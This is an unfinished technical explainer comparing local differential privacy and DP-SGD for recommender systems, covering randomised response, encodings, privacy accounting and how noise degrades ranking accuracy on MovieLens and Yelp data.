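# Local differential privacy and DP-SGD in recommender systems: where each adds noise and what each costs in accuracy

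## Recommender data, differential privacy and measures of accuracy

A recommender system uses records of what many people watched, bought or rated to pick the few films, products or restaurants that a particular person is likely to want. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person, and systems usually achieve it by adding random noise. Under local differential privacy (LDP), each user's device adds noise to the user's data before sending it, so the operator of the system never holds the true records. Under differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the operator collects the true records and adds noise while training the model on them. Both methods usually make the recommendations worse, so a comparison has to consider how much accuracy each loses and how much protection it gives.

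Film ratings can reveal more about a person than their taste in films. Müllner, Lex and colleagues (2023) describe several attacks in *Differential privacy in collaborative filtering recommender systems*. One team trained a classifier on a small set of examples to predict users' gender from their interactions. Another created fake users so that the recommendations would reveal what real users with similar histories had consumed. Membership inference attacks, which He, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, try to determine whether a given person's data was in the training set.

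### From interactions to embeddings

Recommender data form a user-item matrix with one row per user and one column per item. Most of its cells are empty. Explicit feedback fills a cell with a rating, typically one to five stars. Implicit feedback records behaviour such as a click, a view or a purchase, usually coded as 1 for an interaction and 0 for none. Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, consider explicit feedback more dependable, since users give it deliberately and can express dislike. A 0 in implicit data is ambiguous because the user may have disliked the item or never come across it. Researchers often convert ratings into implicit data by counting every rating above some threshold as an interaction.

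Matrix factorisation is the standard way to fill the empty cells. It gives each user u a short list of numbers, p_u, and each item i a list of the same length, q_i. These lists are the embeddings. The predicted score of item i for user u is the dot product p_u · q_i: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Suppose a user has the embedding (2, 0.5). A film at (1.5, 1) then scores 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, a film at (0.5, 2) scores 2, and the first film ranks higher. Nobody decides in advance what the entries mean. Training looks for whatever values best reproduce the known ratings r_ui, by making this sum small:

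> Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)², over all known ratings

Stochastic gradient descent shrinks the sum in small steps. Each step uses a few ratings to compute the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest), then moves the embeddings slightly in the opposite direction. A single rating changes only the embeddings of its user and its item.

In *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, a comparison of LDP and DP-SGD, Parsarad and Wagner (2025) chose five entries per embedding for a dataset of 6,038 users and 3,258 films, so 46,480 numbers represent a matrix of 19.7 million cells. For implicit data, a variant called Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) keeps the embeddings but trains on triples of a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose. Training pushes the chosen item's score above the other's.

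Neural recommenders add neural network layers to this scheme. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) combines matrix factorisation with a network that takes the user and item embeddings as input. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a user's whole row into a few hidden variables and rebuilds the row from them. It then recommends the items whose empty cells were filled with high values.

### The privacy guarantee

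Let A be a randomised computation and D a dataset. A neighbour of D, written D′, is a copy of D with one record added or removed. By the definition that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, use, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

> P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A can be an entire training run, which outputs the finished model. It can also be the step that scrambles data on one phone, which outputs a single noisy report, if we slightly change what counts as a dataset.

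When δ is zero, ε limits how much the output can strengthen an observer's suspicion that a particular person is in the data. If the observer already knows every other record, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies their odds that the person is included by the ratio of the two probabilities above, which is at most e^ε.

| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | A 10% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
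|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the blogger Ted, uses the jump from 10% to 94% to warn about large epsilons. But these figures are upper limits that assume the most revealing output and an observer with near-total knowledge, and most outputs reveal less. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft guide for the US standards agency NIST, describes epsilon up to 1 as strong protection in most cases and notes that many deployments use values up to 20. Ponomareva and colleagues put the usual limit in deep learning at 10. At that value the formal bound by itself rules out very little, so the case for using it has to rest largely on how real attacks perform.

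Differential privacy limits only what the output reveals about a person because their data was included. Even with a tiny epsilon, an observer can draw other inferences. If the data show that most people who like one film also like another, the observer can apply that pattern to anyone, including people who never used the service.

Delta is the slack in the privacy bound, and setting it too high can make the guarantee meaningless. Near and Darais point out that a program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record without noise still satisfies the definition once delta exceeds 1/n, so delta should be far below 1/n. People often describe delta as the probability that the guarantee fails, which is roughly right for that program but too pessimistic for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. *The privacy loss random variable* gives the example of a count with Gaussian noise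 of variance 3 and an epsilon of about 1.1. The privacy loss exceeds epsilon about 5.4% of the time, but mostly by a little. The exact delta is only 0.011 because it weights each bad outcome by how bad it is. DP-SGD needs a delta above zero because it uses Gaussian noise, whereas randomised response, the basic tool of LDP, works with a delta of zero.

The guarantees described so far depend on the privacy unit, which is what counts as "one record". Neighbouring datasets differ by one rating or click at interaction level, and by everything one user contributed at user level. The difference is large because people leave many records. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, if each user contributes at most k records, an interaction-level (ε, δ) guarantee implies a user-level guarantee of (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). With k = 20, an interaction-level epsilon of 2 and delta of 10⁻²⁴ become a user-level epsilon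 of 40 and delta of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The average user in the film dataset mentioned above has 138 ratings, so even an interaction-level epsilon of 0.1 converts to a user-level epsilon of about 13.8 for such a user. Methods that protect the whole user directly can give stronger guarantees than this conversion. Readers still need to know the unit to judge how much protection a reported epsilon provides.

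A smaller ambiguity is how neighbouring datasets differ. Some researchers replace a record with any other record instead of adding or removing one, and Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the same epsilon then gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong.

Two properties of the definition matter most in practice. The first is composition, which means that epsilons add up. If two computations with independent noise each have an epsilon of ε, the probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Each of these can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so the product can change by at most a factor of e^(2ε). Ten analyses of the same data with an epsilon of 0.1 each therefore have a total epsilon of at most 1. Training a recommender takes thousands of noisy steps, and adding up their epsilons gives a needlessly high total, so DP-SGD uses tighter accounting methods.

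The other property is invariance to post-processing. Once an output satisfies the guarantee, no later computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless that computation uses the original data again. An operator who has collected noisy reports under LDP can train any model on them, any number of times, without further privacy loss. Likewise, anyone who obtains the parameters of a model trained with DP-SGD can analyse them indefinitely without exceeding the privacy bound. The exception matters for recommenders because a system may consult a user's true history again when making a recommendation.

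The meaning of epsilon depends on the privacy unit, the neighbour rule and delta, so epsilon values are hard to compare across settings. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, argue that the usual way of reporting epsilon and delta is incomplete and potentially misleading. Parsarad and Wagner warn that the same epsilon does not necessarily give the same protection under LDP and DP-SGD.

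### Measuring accuracy

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of each user's interactions, training on the rest, and checking where the hidden items rank. Recall@k is the share of a user's hidden items that reach the top k. NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also gives more credit to hidden items ranked higher. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) gives a version in which a hidden item at position i within the top k earns 1/log₂(i + 1). Dividing the user's total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

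Privacy noise can lower one measure of accuracy without changing another. Suppose a user has two hidden films, and the model ranks them 3rd and 15th. Recall@10 is 1/2. For NDCG@10, the film in 3rd place scores 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5 and the other scores 0. A perfect ranking would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@10 is 0.5/1.63 = 0.31. If noise moves the first film from 3rd place to 9th, Recall@10 stays at 1/2 but NDCG@10 drops to 0.18.

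RMSE (root mean squared error) applies to predicted star ratings. It is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better. If the model predicts 4, 3 and 4 stars where a user gave 5, 3 and 2, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the RMSE is √(5/3), or about 1.29. RMSE counts every rated test item equally, including those that would never rank near the top of anyone's list, so a change in RMSE is weak evidence about the quality of the top ten recommendations.

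Accuracy loss is the gap in accuracy between a private model and its non-private baseline, the same model trained without noise. If NDCG falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the absolute loss is 0.04 and the relative loss is 10%.

Ranking the whole catalogue for every test user is slow, so many studies rank each hidden item against a small random sample of other items, often about a hundred. This inflates the scores because most of the items ranked above the hidden item are left out of the sample. If the hidden item ranks r-th out of n, each sampled item has a probability of (r − 1)/(n − 1) of ranking above it. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, give the example of a catalogue of 10,000 items and a recommender that always ranks the hidden item 100th. With 99 sampled items, only about one on average ranks above it. Sampling raises Recall@10 from 0 to 1, and NDCG without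 a cut-off from 0.150 to 0.724.

Sampling raises some recommenders' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. In the same example, a second recommender puts one of the five hidden items in 2nd place and the others far down. Its Recall@10 on the full catalogue is 0.2, against 0 for the first recommender, but on the sample it scores 0.57 against 1. When Krichene and Rendle tested real recommenders on film data, sampling made the worst one look best. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) also reports that sampling changes how algorithms rank against each other, and advises against it on small datasets.

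Sampling can hide the accuracy lost to privacy noise. Suppose noise pushes a hidden film from 5th place to 80th in a catalogue of 3,258. On the full ranking, the film drops out of the top ten and Recall@10 falls from 1 to 0. Against 99 sampled films, it would still make the top ten more than 99.9% of the time, so Recall@10 would almost always stay at 1.

### The benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from a few public datasets. The GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota publishes ratings from its film site MovieLens in several sizes, and the review site Yelp publishes reviews of businesses. The filtered rows below show the versions that Parsarad and Wagner used. They removed ratings under three stars, dropped users and items with fewer than five ratings, and kept only Yelp businesses in Arizona.

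| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Cells filled | Ratings per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 4.5% | 166 |
| MovieLens 1M, filtered | 6,038 | 3,258 | 835,614 | 4.2% | 138 |
| MovieLens 10M | about 72,000 | about 10,700 | about 10 million | 1.3% | 140 |
| MovieLens 20M | about 138,000 | about 27,000 | about 20 million | 0.5% | 144 |
| Yelp, filtered | 9,872 | 7,156 | 175,767 | 0.25% | 18 |

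Density matters because noise averages out over many observations. In the filtered data, a MovieLens film has about 256 ratings and a Yelp business about 25, so the same noise per rating obscures more of what the model could learn about the business. The full Yelp release is far larger, with nearly 7 million reviews of 150,346 businesses. Some researchers keep only restaurants and others keep only the 20 most popular categories, so Yelp results from different papers are hard to compare.

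Müllner and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of differentially private recommenders. Of these, 19 used film data, often with no other kind of data. Only one tested a recommender on health data, where the privacy risks are more obvious.

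## Local differential privacy: noise added to each user's data before collection

The basic tool of local differential privacy is randomized response, which predates differential privacy. Warner's *Randomized Response* described it in 1965 as a way to survey people about matters they would rather not confide to an interviewer. To estimate what share of a population belongs to group A, the interviewer has each respondent spin a spinner that only the respondent can see. It points to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and the respondent says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer never learns where the spinner pointed, so a "yes" is evidence about the respondent's group but not proof. Warner noted that the statistics are the same if respondents report their true group with probability p and the other group otherwise, and recommender systems use this simpler version.

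The noise increases the number of respondents needed for a given precision. If half the population belongs to A and p is 0.75, Warner's method needs about 400 people to reach a standard deviation of 0.05, while a direct question needs 100. The method can still be more accurate when people lie. In a survey of 1,000 people where 60% belong to A and a tenth of those would deny it if asked directly, the method's mean squared error with p = 0.7 is 0.40 times that of direct questioning. A recommender gets no such benefit, because a log of clicks contains no evasive answers. Unless the protection persuades more people to share their data, the noise can only reduce accuracy.

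### Flipping one bit

LDP has almost the same definition as the guarantee in the previous section, except that one user's data takes the place of the whole dataset. In the form that Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, use, a mechanism is ε-LDP if, for any two values v and v′ that a user might hold and any possible report y,

> P[report y | value v] ≤ e^ε × P[report y | value v′]

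Take a single bit, 1 if the user watched a certain film and 0 if not. The device reports the true bit with probability p and the opposite bit with probability q, where

> p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and q = 1 / (e^ε + 1)

The proof that this is ε-LDP takes two lines:

> P[report 1 | true bit 1] / P[report 1 | true bit 0] = p / q = e^ε
>
> P[report 0 | true bit 0] / P[report 0 | true bit 1] = p / q = e^ε

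The other ratios are the inverses of these, which are smaller. At an epsilon of 1, the device keeps the bit 73.1% of the time. Warner's p of 0.75 corresponds to an epsilon of ln 3, or about 1.1.

The server can correct for the flips because it knows how often they happen. Suppose n users report on a film, T of them watched it, and C of the reports are 1s. On average, the viewers contribute pT of those 1s and everyone else contributes q(n − T). Solving for T gives the estimate

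> T ≈ (C − qn) / (p − q)

Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true count on average. In the filtered MovieLens 1M data, the average film has 256 ratings from 6,038 users. At an epsilon of 1, it should receive about 1,742 reported 1s, while a film that nobody watched should receive about 1,624. Dividing the difference of 118 by p − q = 0.462 recovers the true count of 256. Any single estimate will be off by some amount because C also varies by chance.

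Ruiz (2026), in *Differential privacy with adjustable preservation of multivariate relationships*, rewrites randomised response as a mixture in which the device reports the true value with some probability and otherwise picks a value uniformly at random. For one bit, that probability is the divisor, p − q. At an epsilon of 1, the device reports the true bit 46% of the time and the result of a coin flip the other 54%.

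### A flipped film profile

A user's history is a row of such bits, one per film, and the device can flip each independently. Parsarad and Wagner use the same two probabilities in their LDP experiments and apply them before the server builds any embeddings. The average user in their MovieLens data has 138 positive bits out of 3,258. The table gives the expected contents of that user's report. Its numbers are calculated from the dataset's averages and are not experimental results.

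| Epsilon per film | Chance of keeping a bit | True 1s in the report | False 1s in the report | Share of 1s that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 72 | 1,482 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 101 | 839 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 131 | 148 | 47.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 137 | 21 | 86.8% |

At an epsilon of 1, the device flips each bit with a probability of 27%. About 101 of the user's 138 true positives survive, but the user has so many 0s that the flips also produce roughly 839 false positives. A reported 1 for a film therefore raises the probability that the user watched it from the base rate of 4.2% to 10.7%.

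The server's correction works on sums over many users, where the flips average out. It doesn't make this individual row more accurate, because one user supplies only one report per film.

Recommenders also need data on which films share an audience, and flipping damages this more than it damages the counts. By Ruiz's exact formula for the loss, randomising two attributes independently multiplies their covariance (here, how far the two audiences overlap beyond chance) by the product of their truth probabilities. For two films at an epsilon of 1, that product is 0.462 × 0.462, so only 21% of the covariance remains. For a pattern across three films, about 10% remains. The server can divide by 0.21 to correct the two-film estimate on average, but this multiplies the random error by nearly five.

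### Dividing epsilon across a profile

An epsilon of 1 per film protects each interaction, but gives a much weaker guarantee for a whole person. If two users each watched 138 films and have none in common, their rows differ in 276 bits, so a given report could be up to e^276 times as likely to come from one as from the other. *Communication-Efficient Publication of Sparse Vectors under Differential Privacy* (Hillebrand, Suppakitpaisarn and Shibuya, 2025) describes this kind of guarantee as metric differential privacy, in which the bound on privacy loss is epsilon multiplied by the number of entries in which two profiles differ. Correlation between films weakens the protection even for a single film. Someone who watched the seventh part of a series probably watched the first six, so an observer can combine the seven noisy entries to infer whether they watched any one of them.

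Protecting the whole profile by splitting one epsilon over all 3,258 films gives each film very little of it. With a total epsilon of 10, the device keeps each bit 50.08% of the time, barely more often than a coin flip would. If every user had exactly 138 films, any two rows would differ in at most 276 bits, so the device could divide the same epsilon by 276 instead and keep each bit 50.9% of the time.

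Alternatively, the device can pick one film at random from the catalogue and use the whole epsilon to report that bit. The report is then as accurate as in the single-bit case, but 6,038 users supply fewer than two reports per film on average. The device can also sample only from the films the user watched. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy*, consider this better for sparse profiles but still find that it causes severe information loss. In the MovieLens data, an average film has 256 viewers, each with about a 1 in 138 chance of picking it, so again fewer than two would report it on average.

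Zhao and colleagues propose compressing the profile instead of sampling from it. The server sends each user a random binary vector. The device projects the profile onto that vector to get a single number, limits it to a fixed range, adds noise, and reports the result. Because each user receives a different vector, the server can recover average values for all items. In theory, the error grows with the square root of the number of items per user, whereas the error of an established sampling method grows with the number itself. Every profile must have the same number of items, so users with short histories add dummy items. If the operator sets that number too low, users with long histories must drop some items, which biases the result.

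Gao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DPLCF*, protect single interactions rather than whole profiles, and argue that hiding all of a user's records would make personalised recommendations impossible. That argument is convincing if the server has to infer each user's taste from the report. It is weaker for their own system, in which the server estimates only how similar items are and the user's device does the personalising. The obstacle there is the number of users, because whole-profile protection would leave so little epsilon per film that the server would need far more reports than most datasets contain to estimate the similarities.

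### Repeated reports

Recommenders collect data continuously, and if every report gets fresh noise, the noise eventually averages out. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives an example in which a device answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times, truthfully with probability 0.75 each time. If 75 of the answers are "yes", the probability that the truth is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. Each answer has an epsilon of 1.1, and these add up under composition to 110 for all 100 answers.

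The usual remedy is memoisation, in which the device draws a noisy answer once, stores it, and returns it for every request. Repeated copies then give an observer no new information about the true answer. But a stored answer of thousands of random bits is unique to the device, so anyone who sees it twice can recognise the user. RAPPOR, which Google built to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, therefore adds noise in two stages. The device stores a permanent noisy answer, then randomly flips some of its bits for each report. An observer with enough reports can average out the second layer of noise and recover the permanent answer, but not the true one. In one configuration, a single report has an epsilon of 1.07, and the total epsilon stays below 4.39 however many reports the observer collects.

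Memoisation works only while the true value stays the same, but viewing histories grow. Suppose a device stores one noisy answer for "not watched" and another for "watched", and switches to the second when the user watches the film. At an epsilon of 1, the two answers differ 61% of the time. When they do, the reported bit changes, which proves that the user has just watched the film. The fresh noise in RAPPOR hides the change at first, but an observer with enough reports from before and after can detect it. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term guarantee assumes a constant value. For values that change quickly, they recommend dividing the total epsilon among the reports. A service that wants monthly updates for a year could then use only a twelfth of its epsilon each month. The device could instead keep its first answer permanently, but then the server would learn nothing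 about what the user watched later.

Numbers that drift, such as the time a person spends in an app, cause a similar problem because nearly every new value would need its own stored answer. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017), the paper on Microsoft's telemetry, introduces a rounding technique for memoising such counters without losing much accuracy or privacy.

Using several devices also weakens the protection. If a phone, a laptop and a television each add separate noise to the same history, the server receives three independent noisy copies. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest sharing one permanent answer across an account, but users must then rely on the operator to set this up properly.

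### Encodings for ratings and large catalogues

Many useful questions have more than two possible answers, such as which film the user watched last or how many stars the user gave it. The simplest extension of randomised response reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1), where d is the number of possible values, and otherwise reports one of the wrong values at random. With six values (one to five stars, or unrated) and an epsilon of 1, the device reports the true value 35% of the time. With 3,258 films and the same epsilon, it does so about once in 1,200 reports.

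Unary encoding avoids this collapse. The device writes the answer as a row of d bits, with a 1 in the position of the chosen film and 0s everywhere else, and flips each bit independently at random. Any two rows differ in two positions, so each bit can use half of the epsilon, however long the row is. Wang and colleagues improve on this by keeping the single 1 with probability 1/2 and turning each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Errors in the 0s matter more because almost all the bits are 0s. For 3,258 films at an epsilon of 1, the change cuts the expected number of false 1s from about 1,230 to 876.

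Local hashing shortens each device's report. The device chooses a random function that sorts all the films into a few groups, about four at an epsilon of 1, and reports a noisy group number together with the function. One report reveals little about any particular film, but the server can combine reports because different devices use different functions. Wang and colleagues show that this is as accurate as their improved unary encoding and needs far less communication. They recommend the simple extension of randomised response when the number of possible values, d, is below 3e^ε + 2, which is about 10 at an epsilon of 1, so it suits star ratings but not film catalogues.

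RAPPOR also handles answers that the operator cannot list in advance, such as web addresses. It encodes each answer in a Bloom filter, a fixed-length row of perhaps 128 bits. Several hash functions (two in Google's version) each set one bit to 1, and the device then adds the two stages of noise to the row. Different answers can set the same bits, so the server has to use regression to test candidate answers against the combined reports. Wang and colleagues note that extra hash functions reduce these collisions but require more noise on each bit.

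*A Validated Privacy-Utility Preserving Recommendation System with Local Differential Privacy* (Rahali, Laurent and colleagues, 2021) uses the RAPPOR scheme to encode a user's list of preferences, such as "Action" and "Fantasy", in a Bloom filter and add noise to it. The server decodes the noisy filter with a machine learning model, assigns the user to a group with similar tastes, and bases its recommendations on that group. The paper's epsilon depends on the number of hash functions but not on the number of preferences in the list, so it covers only one preference. For a list of ten, the epsilon for the whole profile can be ten times as large.

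For star ratings, a device can also add numerical noise. The Laplace mechanism draws this noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides, scaled to the range of the data divided by epsilon. On a five-star scale with an epsilon of 1 per rating, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 stars, so a 4-star rating could easily arrive as 9 or −1. Other mechanisms keep the report within limits. One that Zhao and colleagues describe sends either a fixed high value or a fixed low value, and the high value is more likely for better ratings. At an epsilon of 1, its variance is at most 4.7, compared with 8 for Laplace noise on the same scale.

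Adding noise only to the ratings still gives the server an accurate list of the films each user rated, which is often more sensitive than the ratings themselves. Hillebrand and colleagues point out that one earlier recommender left this list unprotected. Counting "unrated" as one of the possible values protects the list, but the device then has to report on every film in the catalogue.

Reporting on every film takes a lot of data when the catalogue is large, because flipping turns a short list into a dense row. The MovieLens 32M dataset has 87,585 films, and at an epsilon of 1 a nearly empty history would gain more than 23,000 false positives. Hillebrand and colleagues compress the report by giving the device and the server the same stream of random numbers, so that both can generate the same series of random rows. Each row is a possible result of flipping an empty history. The device picks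 a row with probabilities that reproduce the effect of flipping its own history, and sends only the row's position in the series. To keep the search short, it does this separately for small, randomly chosen parts of the catalogue. In tests on 1,000 MovieLens users, the reports took about two bits per rated film, less than sending the true list. But the compression weakens the formal privacy guarantee, raising a nominal epsilon of 1 to 4 with the default settings.

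### Ranking on the server or on the device

If the server trains a recommender on the noisy reports and also produces the recommendations, the noise distorts both what the model learns about films and the row it uses to infer each user's taste. Having more users reduces the first distortion but not the second, because the average MovieLens user still appears to have watched 839 films that they never saw.

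Ranking on the device removes the second problem. In Gao and colleagues' system, each device randomly flips bits in the user's history and uploads the result once. The server computes the similarity of each pair of items: the number of users who have both, divided by the number who have at least one. To correct for the flips, it counts how many reports contain both items, only the first, only the second, or neither. Flipping mixes these four counts in known proportions, so the server can solve four linear equations for the true counts. It then sends every device a list of the items most similar to each item. The device scores a candidate by adding up its similarities to the items in the user's true history, which never leaves the device.

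Accuracy is a better reason than privacy to rank on the device. Gao and colleagues also defend this design on privacy grounds, arguing that recommendations computed on the server could themselves reveal sensitive information, but post-processing already keeps them within the LDP bound if the server computes them only from noisy reports.

Their measurements only partly support that reason. On data from 871 phone users, with an epsilon of 1 per app, they hid one app per user and ranked it against 99 sampled apps. Without noise, the hidden app reached the top ten for 87% of users. With symmetric flips and ranking on the device, the figure was 55% without the server's correction and 37% with it. BPR, trained and run on the server, reached 48%. The two approaches differ in both the model and where ranking happens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. The small number of users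 may explain the poor result with the correction, because the correction amplifies the remaining random error. On MovieLens data with 74,529 users, the correction raised the figure from 68% to 70%, compared with 85% without noise.

On-device ranking needs a model small enough to send and run. Services with large catalogues can have the server choose a shortlist and the device rank it. *PriCoRec* (2026) describes such a system for advertising, in which the device re-ranks the server's top 100 candidates using sensitive features that stay on the device. On one dataset, the device's step took 0.51 of the total 10.32 milliseconds, and larger device models, up to 29 megabytes, ranked better than small ones. The device can only reorder the shortlist, so even with the user's true history it cannot recover a film that noise in the reports kept off the list.

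## DP-SGD: noise added to gradients during central training

Under DP-SGD, the operator holds the users' true histories, so the privacy guarantee covers only what training produces. Song and colleagues (2013) and Bassily and colleagues (2014) published early versions. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) adapted the method to neural networks and found a way to compute a much tighter bound on its epsilon.

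DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients during training. Abadi and colleagues reject the simpler method of adding noise to the finished model because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move a neural network's final parameters. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model. A single record's gradient is easier to control because the server can shorten it.

### One training step

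Suppose there are N training examples and the server wants about B of them per batch. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Include each example in the batch independently, with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that its length is at most C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
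5. Divide the result by B.
6. Multiply it by the learning rate and subtract it from the parameters.

C is the clipping norm and σ is the noise multiplier. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and is unchanged. The first gradient was ten times as long as the second and is now only twice as long, so clipping distorts the average even before DP-SGD adds noise.

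The noise must mask the effect of adding or removing any one example, so clipping is necessary to limit how much that changes the sum. The change has length at most C, and the noise scales with C, so the privacy of a step depends on σ and not on C. A larger C preserves more of each gradient but also adds more noise.

DP-SGD must add noise to the summed gradients before dividing by the batch size. The formula in Parsarad and Wagner's paper adds it after averaging, which would make the noise 256 times as large at their batch size, but Opacus, the software library they used, adds it to the sum.

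Computing a separate gradient for each example takes much more memory than ordinary training, which needs only the batch's total gradient. *LazyDP* (Lim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes a workaround that makes two passes through the calculation. The first finds only the length of each gradient, and the second computes a weighted total, using weights that apply the clipping. The resulting model is mathematically the same as if DP-SGD had computed each gradient separately.

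### From the noise multiplier to epsilon

Random batches strengthen the privacy guarantee because an observer doesn't know whether a given example took part in a step. If a step is ε-differentially private for the examples in its batch, sampling lowers its epsilon for the whole dataset to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), where q is the sampling rate. For example, sampling at a rate of 1% lowers an epsilon of 1 to about 0.017.

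A privacy accountant combines the privacy loss from each training step into one total. Adding up the epsilons would be right only if every step revealed as much as its bound allows. With Gaussian noise, some steps reveal more than others and some even mislead the observer, so the total usually grows much more slowly than the sum of the epsilons.

Rényi accountants make use of this by tracking an average over outputs instead of a worst case. Berlowitz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *EANA*, give the definition for an order α above 1:

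> D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[(P[A(D) = s] / P[A(D′) = s])^(α − 1)]

Here E is the average over outputs s of A(D). These values add up from step to step. At the end, the accountant converts the total R into an ordinary guarantee with

> ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

and keeps the α that gives the smallest epsilon.

For Gaussian noise without sampling, each step adds α/(2σ²) to R. With σ = 10, 100 steps give a total R of α/2, and at a delta of 10⁻⁵ the best α gives an epsilon of 5.3. One of these steps alone has an epsilon of 0.485, so adding the epsilons of all 100 steps would give 48.5.

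With sampling, the accountant has to compute each step's contribution numerically. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps with a sampling rate q of 1%, σ = 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. Their moments accountant, the forerunner of the Rényi method, gives an epsilon of 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gives 9.34. In their analysis, epsilon grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ for T steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

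Parsarad and Wagner used a PRV (privacy random variable) accountant, which numerically approximates the whole distribution of the privacy loss and gives a tighter bound than the Rényi method. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. The Rényi method gives an epsilon of 3.43, and the distribution method gives 1.96. The training is identical, so part of the difference between two papers' epsilons can come from the accountant.

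### Sparse gradients and dense noise

Most of a recommender's parameters are usually in its embedding tables, and each example's gradient is zero in all but a few rows. Lim and colleagues cite a standard benchmark recommender in which one training step reads only 0.03% of the table.

DP-SGD has to add noise to every row. Berlowitz and colleagues explain that DP-SGD's privacy guarantee assumes an observer who can see the model after each step. If the server added noise only to the rows in use, that observer could compare two successive models and see which items were in the batch.

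The noise can be large compared with the gradient. Take the 3,258 films in the filtered MovieLens data, with eight numbers per film, as in the matrix factorisation part of Parsarad and Wagner's NCF model. The table has 26,064 entries. With a batch size of 256, C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise vector has a typical length of

> σC√26,064 / 256 = 161.4 / 256 ≈ 0.63

The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and reaches 1 only if all 256 gradients have full length and point in the same direction. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the average's length would be about 1/√256, or 0.06, a tenth of the noise length. Also adding noise to a table of 6,038 user embeddings would raise the noise length to 1.07.

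The noise affects rare items most because every item's row receives the same amount of it, while popular items receive far more gradients. With 80% of the interactions used for training, one pass takes about 2,611 steps, and in that pass the noise in one film's row accumulates to a length of about 0.56. Each interaction with the film contributes at most 1/256. The table compares the accumulated noise with the contribution from interactions, and omits the learning rate because it scales both equally.

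| Training interactions with the film | Largest possible signal in one pass | Noise divided by signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 36 |
| 20 | 0.078 | 7.2 |
| 205 (the average film) | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 0.07 |

A film needs about 145 training interactions before its signal can match the noise. Longer training helps if the gradients keep pointing the same way, because the signal then grows with the number of passes, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. But each pass raises epsilon. Larger batches reduce the noise per step, but they also raise epsilon by increasing the sampling rate.

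Negative sampling makes it harder to define an example. In BPR, one example is a triple of a user and two items, so its gradient covers three rows. The parts for the two items always have the same length and point in opposite directions, so after clipping, the chosen item's part has length at most C/√2, or about 0.71C.

Other models treat each negative as a separate training example. If each interaction comes with four negatives, removing one interaction removes five gradients, and clipping them separately protects a single gradient better than it protects the whole interaction. The server can fix this by summing the five gradients and clipping the total.

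Picking negatives only from items missing from the user's history causes a subtler problem. Removing one film from that history makes it available as a negative for the user's other interactions, so the gradients for those interactions can change too. Drawing negatives from the whole catalogue avoids this, but about 4% of the average MovieLens user's negatives would then be films the user had chosen.

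### Protecting a whole user

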